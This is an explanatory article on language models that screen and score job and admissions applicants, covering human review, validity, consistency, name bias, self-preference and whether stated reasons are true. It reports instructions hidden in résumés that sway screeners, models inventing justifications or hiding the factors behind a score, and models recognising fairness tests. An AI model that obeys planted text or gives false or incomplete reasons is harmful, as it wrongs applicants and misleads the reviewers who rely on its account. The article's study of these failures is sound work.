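# High-stakes decisions by language models: human review and the duties of the engineers who deploy them

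## When does a language model's output become a decision about a person?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on large collections of text and sell access to them. The same model can draft an email for one customer and, for another, compare a résumé with a job description and return a score from 0 to 100. Some employers, universities and public agencies now use language models in roughly this way to screen, score or rank applicants.

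The outcome is often a high-stakes decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's job, education, housing, credit, health care, benefits or legal status. Several companies may be involved. The model maker trains the language model, and a vendor builds a screening tool on it and sells the tool to a deployer, the organisation that uses it on people. In hiring, the deployer is the employer, whose own engineers sometimes build the tool instead.

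Most deployers say that a person stays involved. In the broad sense, human review is any check of the model's output by a person, before or after it takes effect, from a careful second reading to a click on "confirm". Meaningful review requires a reviewer with the authority, knowledge, information and time to reach a different result.

### One application, from upload to rejection

Employers turn to screening software largely because they receive so many applications. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy, based on a survey by the UK's Institute of Student Employers (ISE). In the ISE's 2025 poll, 155 large companies hired about 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications, according to *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (Times Higher Education, 2025).

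Suppose a programmer applies for one such job, as a backend engineer. The online form starts with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the country. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found employers using these "kill questions" to filter out people they could not employ (*Key findings*, a chapter of its 2026 report on automated recruitment). A fixed rule does this filtering, without a language model.

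Software then turns her résumé into plain text, which columns and text boxes make difficult. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) measured the errors with the F1 score, which falls when software extracts something wrong or misses something it should have extracted; a perfect score is 1. On a set of real résumés, Claude 4 alone scored 0.919 overall but only 0.548 on long passages describing jobs and education. A pipeline that first analysed the page layout scored 0.854 on those passages. These passages contain much of what a recruiter would want to know, and anything lost in extraction is missing from every later step.

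Next the program assembles a prompt, the text it sends to the model. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a research system for screening résumés, combines a persona (the model should act as a job-hunting support expert), an instruction, a list of criteria and a few labelled example résumés, then adds the applicant's own. The criteria are written in ordinary sentences. For example, a prompt in *ConFit v3* (2026) lists required degrees, licences and technical skills, with the rule that each mandatory criterion a candidate fails to meet makes the match worse.

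*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compares six forms a model's answer can take: a shortlist-or-reject answer, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. A shortlist-or-reject answer already includes a weighing of the candidate's qualifications, which a checklist leaves to somebody else.

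If the answer is a score, someone has to choose a cutoff, and the choice is less innocent than it looks. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues searched for the score that best separated the model's own "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. A score of 60 therefore goes with a shortlisting on the one model and with a rejection on the other two, and an employer that changes models but keeps its old cutoff has changed its hiring standard, perhaps without noticing. (Whether the score tracks the qualification or later performance it should measure, its validity, is a further matter.)

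The programmer appears as a row on a recruiter's dashboard, with a score or a colour and perhaps a few sentences of explanation. If she falls below the cutoff, an automatic email tells her that the employer has rejected her application.

Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against the software company Workday depends partly on who rejected his job applications. Carrier writes in the National Law Review that Mobley applied for dozens of jobs through Workday's tools without success and alleges disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a legally protected group, whatever the intent. Workday answers that the employers make the final decision. Mobley replies that some rejections came within hours or even minutes, which suggests to him that no employer had looked at his applications.

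### Four arrangements of people and model

Both sides can describe the same software and disagree about who decides, because the answer depends on what people do around it.

In a fully automatic system, the output takes effect without human action, as when a score below the cutoff triggers a rejection email. Few would dispute that the model's output is then the decision.

Under case-by-case approval, a person confirms every output before it takes effect. This can still be nearly automatic, because a recruiter who confirms 200 rejections in ten minutes spends an average of three seconds on each. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can also lead reviewers to approve outputs they should reject.

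Under selective review, a person sees only some cases, such as the top of a ranking, borderline scores or applicants who appeal. The model's output is final for everyone else. Review on appeal also depends on applicants knowing there is something to appeal, but the ICO found most of the privacy information it examined too vague to tell candidates how employers were processing their data.

Lastly, the model may only summarise a résumé or an interview, while a person does all the judging. Although this gives the model the smallest formal role, it can still affect the decision, because the person judges from the summary and will miss any qualification it leaves out unless someone opens the original.

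### A thousand applicants and one recruiter

A language model can in effect decide who is rejected even when a company says that humans make its decisions. Suppose a thousand people apply for a job. The model scores every résumé and the software sorts them by score. A recruiter reads the top 50 carefully, invites eight people to interview and closes the vacancy, and the system then sends rejections to the rest. The company's policy states that a human makes every hiring decision, but this is true only for the 50 applicants whose résumés the recruiter read. The model's ranking decided the other 950 rejections, because no person opened those applications and their contents could affect the result only through the model.

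Suppose that one of the 950 applicants below the top 50 meets every stated criterion but ranks 400th because the extraction step lost half her work history. This is a wrongful rejection, the rejection of someone who meets the stated criteria. The recruiter cannot prevent it, however skilled, because the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. At three minutes each, those take two and a half hours to read, while all 1,000 would take 50 hours. Reading the other 950 would eliminate the time saving that justified the tool.

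A language model's ranking of job applicants is an assessment of each person, and the employer acts on it as one. Recruiters were rejecting people unread long before language models. Someone who stops after reading fifty of 1,000 paper applications also rejects 950 people unread, and the order of the pile may be no fairer than the model's. But that order reflects arrival time or luck, and nobody mistakes it for an assessment of the applicants.

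The ICO found much the same pattern in evidence it gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them regarded their tools as support for decisions that people made, but *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the ICO's report, describes frequent signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager's training requires a review of all scores, which are marked red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button. It contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile, answers and CV before deciding.

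A language model's output becomes a decision about a person when it takes effect before anyone with a real chance of changing the result has considered that person's case. This has to be judged separately for each applicant, because in the same system, a model's score can be the decision for one applicant while a human reviewer makes the decision for another applicant for the same job.

Recruiters may not notice when a model's output becomes the decision. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters between September and December 2025. Most insisted that they were in charge, but one of these moved the 15% of candidates whom an automated agent had approved on to interview "almost blindly", and another saw no need to double-check whom her filter removed. A third put AI summaries of interviews in the hiring manager's file and said that people very rarely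 went back to the transcript. Nearly all the interviewees came from a call for recruiters who already used such tools, so the study cannot show how common these habits are. It does show that a recruiter's sincere report of being in control is poor evidence of review. Wrongly removing a candidate is harder to correct than wrongly approving one, because an interviewer can still catch a wrong approval but never meets the candidates who were removed.

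### What general language models changed

Screening software predates language models. Liu, Eaton and colleagues, in *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, trace it to the online job boards of the 1990s, which made applying easier and led employers to adopt software for storing and tracking applications. Keyword filters dropped résumés that lacked the expected terms. Other tools used statistical models built on past hiring data, which carried well-known risks. Amazon abandoned one tool after finding that it penalised résumés containing the word "women's" (World Economic Forum, *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane*, 2025).

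An employer can use a general language model without training it on its data, by describing the job in plain language. The model can match an applicant's line about designing PostgreSQL tables to a requirement for database skills, whereas a keyword filter would need the exact term. This helps applicants who describe their experience in unusual words.

The same flexibility creates problems that a keyword filter does not have. A model can give different outputs for the same input. To allow for this, Roy and colleagues ran each résumé through each model 20 times, even though they had set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. Applicants can also hide instructions in their résumés, because the model receives both the résumé and the employer's instructions as text. In Roy and colleagues' tests, such instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without protective measures, and less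 than 6% of the time once the system clearly separated résumé text from instructions and specified who could change the rules.

A single engineer can build a screener in days at very little cost, using code to extract text, a page of criteria, a paid connection to a model and a spreadsheet for the scores. The model maker's usage policy, which sets contractual rules for what customers may do with its models, still applies to the engineer, but no technical obstacle remains. Recruiters can also use a model to assess résumés without an engineer's help. One told Surati and colleagues that she asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a résumé and a job description, and called the result "a helpful tip".

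A team that trained a model on past hires had some outcomes to test it against, although the records also contained prejudices. An engineer who avoids that work by writing a prompt has no outcomes to test against unless somebody collects them. Roy and colleagues recommend small pilot studies for each type of job before an employer relies on the scores, but nothing in the software requires anyone to run one.

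### How many employers use them

Estimates of AI adoption range from about a quarter of employers to nearly all of them, mostly because the surveys measure different things. Few of the surveys separate language models from other AI.

SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, ran the most informative of the large surveys in December 2025, for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. The survey found that 39% of organisations used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in human resources. These figures are rough, because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives its sample as 1,908 people in the text but 1,722 in the methodology. The 27% includes employers that use AI only to schedule interviews or place job advertisements, so the share that uses it to score or rank people is probably smaller.

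Two other sources point to modest but growing use. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) found that employers in New Jersey made limited use of AI at every stage of hiring, and used it more for non-managerial jobs than for managerial ones. In the UK charity sector, the job board CharityJob had a sample of 145 recruiters, according to its *AI in Job Applications 2026*. Its *AI in recruitment* (2026) reports that 30% of them had ever used AI in recruitment, up from 16% a year earlier, and that writing job descriptions was among the main uses.

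Polls by companies that sell résumé or hiring services give higher figures, which vary widely. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells résumé services. In it, 35% said their companies screen or rank applications with AI. Only 19% used it to screen people out before a human looked, and 6% let it advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to People Matters. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from the rival résumé company MyPerfectResume, puts the share of employers whose AI rejects candidates before any human review at 65%. The two polls may have reached different kinds of employer. The wording may also explain part of the gap, since "automatically rejects" could include rejections based on a simple question about work permits. In the UK, the background-checking company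 Zinc polled 1,000 HR and talent professionals, and 37% said they had automated rejections entirely.

The most quoted figure, that about 88% of companies use AI for initial screening, has the weakest support. The World Economic Forum article that states it names no source and goes on to present an AI interviewer made by the company micro1. The National Law Review has since repeated the number. Applicants seem to believe something similar. ISE's *Students use AI to compete yet oppose AI assessment* describes a survey in which 95% of candidates thought that employers shortlist with AI, and contrasts this belief with ISE's own data from employers.

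These surveys cover only hiring, so they do not support estimates of use in university admissions or in public agencies' decisions about benefits. Even for hiring, they do not show how many employers reject people on a score that nobody checks. ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. Its evidence comes from employers who volunteered to show a regulator their hiring process, so it yields no national rate. Employers who did not volunteer were probably no more careful.

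## How well do language models judge applicants?

A language model can be good at one part of judging applicants and bad at another, and researchers have tested four parts separately. For the programmer who applied for the backend job, validity in these tests means her score falls if she lacks a skill the job requires. Consistency means she gets the same result if the software runs again or lists the candidates in a different order. Equal treatment of groups means her résumé would do as well under a different name. Truthfulness means the reasons on the recruiter's dashboard match her résumé and include whatever affected her score.

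Most of the evidence comes from experiments with synthetic or edited résumés, which let researchers know in advance which candidate is better. None of these experiments compares a model's scores with how people later performed in the job. They can therefore show that a screener misses the absence of a required qualification, but not that the people it ranks highly become good employees. Every commercial model tested in the experiments below also had a successor by December 2026, although vendors' tools may still use older models.

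### Missing qualifications

The November 2026 audit by Roy and colleagues, which also supplied the six answer forms and the score cutoffs described earlier, tests validity in the most detail. It starts from 14 job descriptions in India, covering IT, legal services, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a résumé that met every required qualification and had none of the preferred extras. The researchers then chose three required qualifications to remove and three preferred ones to add. Removing them in every combination gave seven weaker versions per job, and adding them in every combination gave seven stronger ones. With the originals, that made 210 résumés. Fifteen specialists compared some of the pairs, and about 80% of their 186 judgments agreed with the intended order, so that order is open to some dispute.

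Four models with downloadable weights judged the résumés. For each model, the table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which its average judgment fell after all three required qualifications were removed from the résumés.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
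| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

When applicants lacked required qualifications, their scores almost always fell, but the shortlist-or-reject answer often stayed the same. When only one required qualification was missing, Nemotron-3-Ultra's shortlisting rate did not fall in any of the 14 jobs.

For example, MiniMax-M3 gave one backend engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0 over 20 runs. Removing the evidence of three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, while adding three preferred qualifications to the original raised it to 81.2. Yet when the researchers asked for a yes-or-no answer, the model shortlisted every version in every run. Its answers switch from "reject" to "shortlist" at a score of about 53, so the version that scored 59.5 still passed. An employer that regards those three required skills as mandatory would have interviewed an applicant whose résumé showed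 none of them, and the answer "shortlist" would not have indicated that they were missing.

A checklist, which lets the employer apply its own rule to the items, only partly solves the problem. All four models reliably spotted added preferred qualifications, but they were much less reliable at noticing when required ones had been removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of these gaps and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

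The models also give the same requirement very different weights. For a mid-level backend engineer, Roy and colleagues estimate that losing the evidence of SQL lowers the score by nearly 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by less than 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Losing the evidence of automated testing raises the score from DeepSeek by about 2 points. Nobody at the employer chose these weights, and they can't be seen from total scores alone.

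Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, compared candidates in pairs. They defined candidate A as better than candidate B if A had every relevant qualification that B had, plus at least one more, so they did not have to decide how much weight each qualification deserved. They used 186 real job descriptions to build pairs that differed by one, two or three qualifications. The model could choose either candidate or decline to choose, and the researchers counted how often it chose the better one.

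When the candidates differed by three qualifications, five of the nine models averaged above 95% accuracy. When they differed by only one, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% of the pairs that Claude had written and 90% of those that Gemini had written. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% and 93%, and the small GPT-4o-mini in only 50% and 59%. Castleman and colleagues suspect that such close pairs are common in competitive hiring, where many applicants are near the cutoff. Accuracy fell by another 9 percentage points on average when they tested real résumés from a Reddit forum, so the results from the generated pairs overstate how well the models judge real ones.

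For the median model, 93% of the errors were refusals to choose, and 7% were choices of the worse candidate. Refusals are less harmful because a recruiter can look into a case that the model declined to decide. However, many screening systems do not allow a model to decline, and a model that ranks applicants has to put one of them first.

Larger and newer models generally did better in this study, and all nine have since been superseded, so today's best models may well score higher. But a capable model is still useless for screening if it approves everyone. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models acted as a human-resources manager and assessed completed questionnaires. None of them rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate.

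There is less evidence on university admissions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had a language model grade essays for a US master's programme on seven qualities, including grammar, clarity and commitment to public service. They then weighted the grades to predict the ratings of five admissions officers. The resulting scores correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings, which leaves about half of the variation in those ratings unexplained. The correlation measures only agreement with the officers, whose own judgment could be wrong. The weighting also relied on essays that people had rated, so an admissions office that simply asks a model for a score lacks this calibration.

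### The same applicant, asked about differently

A person comparing two résumés should reach the same conclusion whichever comes first. Roy and colleagues showed four models each pair of résumés in both orders, and all four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time; otherwise they declared a tie or picked the weaker one. The models also chose from lists of four résumés, shown in all 24 possible orders. They picked the strongest candidate most often when it was listed last, and less often the closer it was to the top.

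Other models show the opposite bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five models ranked four applicants, and the first one listed gained 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. This effect is much smaller, and the set-up allowed ties. But because the direction differs between studies, an employer cannot correct for order with a fixed adjustment. It can run every comparison in both orders and accept only results that hold in both, which doubles the number of comparisons, or it can have the model score each applicant alone.

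Even when a model scores each applicant separately, the score can depend on which model is used. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes a summer research programme at Purdue University that used a model to score about 1,200 statements of purpose out of 18. Staff compared three OpenAI models, all now superseded. For applicants to whom GPT-5.2 gave 13 points or more, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about 2 points or less. For those it gave less than 10, the gap averaged 4 points or more. The models therefore disagreed most about the applicants who looked weakest, whom a reader working down a ranking is least likely to reach. Staff made no formal comparison with human graders, so nobody knows which model was most accurate. They found that scoring became more consistent when they replaced criteria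 such as "contagious enthusiasm" with things a reader can observe, such as having applied for competitive opportunities.

Small changes to a prompt can matter even more than a change of model. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 synthetic college applications from statistics on real US applicants and had four open models from 2024 admit or reject them. For moderately selective colleges, Gemma 2 admitted 74.2% of applicants when the prompt gave only the range of the college's acceptance rate, and 33.3% of the same applicants when it gave the exact rate. Llama 3.1 rejected nearly everyone when the prompt demanded a one-word answer, but admitted people from the same pool at plausible rates when the prompt also required a short justification. These models are old and small, and a larger one would probably be less sensitive to wording.

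### Matched résumés

Researchers use matched résumés to test whether a name alone changes a model's judgment of an applicant. They write one application, copy it and change only the name, using names that readers associate with, say, Black women or White men. The model then judges both versions. Since everything else is identical, any systematic difference must come from the name. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to real employers, who called back applicants with White-sounding names more often.

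Pairs in which both copies get the same answer cancel out, so the result depends on the rest. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named copy advances, *c* the number in which only the Black-named copy does, and *N* the number of all pairs. Then

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

and a positive gap favours White-sounding names.

Early work on language models found the familiar bias against minority groups. Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) examined models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description and do not write answers. Castleman and colleagues cite it as evidence of this bias and contrast it with their own results from newer models.

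Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, traced how bias changed across 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, wrote four matched pairs of applications for each, and had every model decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women.

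The shift across generations from favoring White-sounding names to favoring Black-sounding ones is well supported for recent models but weakly supported for early ones, where the evidence comes from one model that said yes to 91% of all applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that model makers overshot in their efforts to train away bias and then came closer to neutral. This fits OpenAI's models, which went from a gap of 2.1 points in favor of White-sounding names to 0.6 points in favor of Black-sounding ones, and then to no clear gap with GPT-5.4-mini in 2026. But the study did not examine the models' training.

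In the same data, an applicant's chances depended far more on which model the employer used than on the applicant's name. Claude 3 Haiku advanced 25% of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%. The name gaps still matter, because a 2-point gap applied to a million applications changes the outcome for many people and always favors the same group.

A model that favours a group at one step of hiring may disadvantage it at another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models 120 résumés under male, female and gender-neutral names and asked separately how qualified each person was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Across all models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most models proposed lower pay for women. The pay gap averaged under 3 cents in the dollar across industries and was largest,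 at 11 cents, in one model's offers for consulting jobs. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. The paper draws on a 2024 thesis, and the models it tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, have long been superseded. It is still relevant to how audits are designed, because an audit of hiring alone would have missed the disadvantage in pay.

Details other than names can also signal an applicant's background. In the admissions experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, models favoured applicants from poorer families even when academic performance was equal. When the prompt did not state the exact acceptance rate, the odds of admission for applicants eligible for a fee waiver were between 1.9 and 5.9 times those of other applicants. Some colleges would want a model to take hardship into account, but in this experiment no college had decided whether it should count, or how much.

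### Why studies of bias disagree

One study finds bias against Black applicants, another finds bias in their favour and a third finds none. The findings differ partly because the studies tested different models, as the results of Gao and colleagues show, and partly because the tests took different forms. Vohra and Ravikiran used relatively recent models (Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) and planned 36 comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about two "significant" results at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter standard. No name effect met it, including the one in hiring, where the models rated applicants with Black-sounding names about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale.

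They also found a flaw in a common kind of test. When models saw four copies of one application under names associated with four racial groups, they ranked the copies equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models answered in 89% of cases that it was a test of fairness or bias. They also ranked the copies equal every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties came from the applications being identical, not from the models hiding a racial preference. Such a tie does not show how a model would treat the same names in a real pool, where candidates differ.

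Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test. They gave the four applicants in each list different levels of quality and rotated the names, so that every group appeared equally often at each level and in each position. A name effect would show up only in the average over many lists. The models' responses identified such a list as a fairness test, unprompted, in just 2% of cases. In hiring, the results ruled out a penalty of the size they were looking for against Black-sounding names. Their study also has a weakness, since it used only 12 basic profiles for each field.

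The studies also differ in sample size. Gao and colleagues had enough pairs to detect gaps below 1 point in a single model, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models for their main estimates. Qwen3.5, which appears in both studies, favoured Black-sounding names by 1 point in the larger one. A preference that small could easily disappear in a pooled average, so the two results are compatible.

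Averages can hide much larger differences. Roy and colleagues report little or no name bias in their main text, but their appendix lists 29 significant differences between groups for Nemotron-3-Ultra and none for the other three models. Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames from legally protected castes with other Indian surnames and found no significant overall effect. Yet GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened résumé at 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". Other differences went in the opposite direction, so the average difference stayed near zero. Random variation between runs may explain some of these differences.

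Some studies measure models' opinions of groups rather than their treatment of applicants. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models whether they agreed with general statements about groups, and all ten leaned towards female managers and older workers. A model's opinion of older workers in general is poor evidence of how it would score a particular 58-year-old accountant. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) did test hiring, and found significant demographic bias in general models when it compared them with a model built for the purpose. An employer cannot settle the matter by choosing one of these studies, so the pilot study it needs anyway, on its own model and prompt, should also test for demographic bias.

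### Résumés that a model wrote

Many applicants now write with the same models that employers use for screening. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested how models judge résumé text they wrote themselves. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had several models rewrite each opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without being told who had written which.

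Xu and colleagues found that the major models favoured their own text over human writing, with a bias of 67% to 82% after controlling for writing quality. This bias is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means that the model would choose its own summary in 91 of 100 otherwise equal pairs and the human one in 9. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

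The advantage in real hiring is probably smaller, because the models received only the summaries, whereas a screener normally reads the whole résumé, and the jobs and shortlists were simulated. Newer models have also replaced those tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Telling the model to ignore where a text came from, or letting several models vote, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

Human reviewers, by contrast, may be biased against AI-written text. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants to the master's programme in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was probably AI-written, although the programme forbade it. Admissions officers gave markedly lower ratings to essays they believed to be AI-written, and these ratings were also lower than the model-based scores for the same essays. The same polished writing might therefore raise an applicant's score from a model and lower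 her rating from a person, though neither effect has much to do with her ability to do the work.

### Are the stated reasons true?

The explanation that comes with a score can misstate what is in the résumé or misrepresent what influenced the decision. For the second kind of failure, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that influenced the decision, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. In its example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and gives the woman a 74% chance of being more qualified. If her sex helped her and the explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills, the explanation is incomplete even if every statement in it is true.

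An improper request from an employee can sway an unprotected screener, as can the planted text described earlier. Roy and colleagues made 2,191 comparisons between a model's ordinary assessment and its assessment of the same applicant under such pressure, and checked the justifications against the résumés. In 93 cases the decision flipped as the manipulator wanted, and in all 93 the justification had a new fault. In one, the model marked requirements as met that it had previously marked as unmet, though the applicant's qualifications were the same. Among the 2,098 decisions that did not flip, only 8 justifications had a new fault.

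New faults were rare unless a manipulation succeeded, so the claim in the paper's abstract that decisions and justifications "often" diverge is too strong for ordinary use. But the faults appeared where a recruiter would most need a warning, because a wrong decision looks sound when a false explanation supports it. The count also covers only new faults, so it leaves out any mistake the model made both times.

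Models also give false reasons without any manipulation. When Castleman and colleagues presented two equally qualified candidates, the models sometimes acknowledged that the two were equal and then justified a choice with an invented difference, such as "better formatting" in résumés with similar formatting. Omitted reasons are harder to detect. *Thought Branches* (2025) studies the reasoning that models write when they assess résumés, and reports that biases about race and gender are "virtually never mentioned". A reviewer who checks this reasoning for prejudice will therefore rarely find any, even if the applicant's name affected the assessment.

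Models' explanations do sometimes match the factors that affected their decisions. In the explanations that Nghiem and colleagues collected, models cited being the first in the family to attend college in 67% of cases and eligibility for a fee waiver in 44%, but the applicant's postcode in only 5%. The first two factors had large effects on decisions, while postcodes had very little. Models may be more likely to cite a factor that sounds like a respectable reason.

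Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Gerszberg and colleagues found that requiring an explanation made the models they tested between 15% and 40% less likely to hire, depending on the names and instructions used. An employer that screens with scores alone and requests an explanation only when someone complains may therefore get reasons for a decision the model would not have made in the first place.

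Aggarwal and colleagues required the model to support every score with an excerpt from the applicant's statement, and considered this their most valuable design choice for human review. A reader can check a quotation in seconds and catch a qualification that the model made up, but can't tell from the quotation whether the applicant's name or age also affected the score. To find that out, someone has to change the name or age and run the application again several times, because a single different score could be chance.

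## Why should a person decide, and what speaks against it?

A language model that misses a required skill or invents a reason may still judge applicants better than the recruiter who would otherwise read their résumés, so the model's faults alone cannot justify human review. The five main arguments for human review support different requirements. By one argument, a person should take a second look at each application, while by another, a named executive would be enough, even one who never opens an application.

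### Catching errors

The most common argument for human review is that models make mistakes about individual applicants, and a person who looks at the same application will notice some of them. If that person looked before the rejection went out, the employer would wrongly reject fewer people.

The conclusion also assumes that the reviewer fixes more decisions than she spoils. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones fixes 120 and spoils 40. If the employer then buys a better model that gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer, working at the same rates, fixes 30 and spoils about 48, so her review adds more errors than it removes. At these rates, review does more harm than good once the model's error rate falls below about 8%.

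A defender of review can answer that the two mistakes are not equally harmful. In a benefits office, wrongly refusing a disabled claimant is usually much worse than wrongly paying one, so a reviewer who looks only at refusals may be worth having even if she overturns some that were correct. That is a fair reply, but it depends on how often reviewers actually correct wrong refusals and how often they overturn correct ones, which we can learn only from experiments on reviewers.

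### Somebody to answer for it

One argument for requiring a person to make the decision is accountability. When someone wrongly loses a job, somebody should have to explain the decision, put it right and bear the consequences. A model can't bear them because it has no position to lose and no money to pay in compensation.

An organization can be responsible for decisions that no person reviews. A railway company is responsible for its automatic signals even though no employee watches each one, and an employer could accept full responsibility for rejections that nobody reviewed. Adding a reviewer can make it harder to tell who is responsible. A recruiter who confirms 200 rejections in ten minutes has formally approved them all without considering any. If one is unlawful, her employer can blame her, and the vendor can point to the employer, as Workday does in Mobley's lawsuit.

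The argument still justifies requiring human control. Accepting responsibility means little unless someone at the employer can change the cutoff, switch the tool off and reopen past rejections, and knows that others will question her about them. This requirement applies however accurate the model is, but it concerns the system as a whole and does not require anyone to read the programmer's résumé.

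### Reasons and a hearing

An employer or agency with power over someone's prospects owes that person the reasons that affected its decision, and a chance to respond to someone who can still change it. A model's explanation can leave out what affected its score, and an automated screener that has already emailed a rejection gives the applicant no such chance. So a person should decide, or at least be available to reconsider.

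One objection is that people rarely provide any of this. Companies sent form letters to rejected applicants long before they had language models, and a manager who disliked a candidate's accent could always write that she was not the right "fit". A model could do better in one respect, because it can reread a corrected résumé at any hour for a few cents, which no recruiter will do for a thousand people.

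Employers can have a duty even though most of them neglect it, but the duty is stronger when more is at stake. A company with one vacancy and 1,000 applicants owes the unsuccessful ones less than an agency owes a family whose housing benefit it stops, because the applicants can apply elsewhere and the family can't. The law turns parts of this duty into rights to an explanation, which differ by country. The midnight rereading also covers only mistakes of fact. An applicant who thinks the criterion itself is unfair has to reach a person with the authority to change it.

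### Cases nobody foresaw

Employers write their criteria before they see the applicants, and some applicants will not fit them. A refugee may hold a degree from a university that can no longer confirm it. Rejecting him for lack of a verified degree follows the rule but defeats its purpose, which was to find out whether he had the training. A person can notice this and make an exception, and so should be allowed to override the model's result. Joseph Fuller of Harvard says in Communications of the ACM that efficient screening filters necessarily exclude many strong candidates who would need only a little extra training.

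Discretion also allows favouritism, and there is good evidence that managers use it badly. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers overrule it. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test made worse hires, judged by how long the recruits stayed. If the managers had mostly been spotting talent that the test missed, their recruits should have stayed longer.

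The study is strong evidence against letting recruiters follow their instincts, but it is less relevant to the refugee's case. The jobs were fairly routine, so managers probably had little relevant knowledge that the test lacked, and an average over many exceptions cannot show that each was a mistake. An employer could allow exceptions only when the reviewer names a fact that the model did not have or that the criteria did not anticipate, and later compare how those recruits turned out.

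Language models have narrowed this gap, since they can consider a letter explaining a two-year absence if prompted to. But someone still has to think of that instruction beforehand, which is the difficulty the argument starts from.

### Ten employers and one model

The last argument is about the labour market as a whole. Every employer sometimes rejects good candidates, who can normally apply elsewhere. But if the next employer uses the same model, it is likely to make the same mistake. A fair market therefore needs varied judgments, which human recruiters supply.

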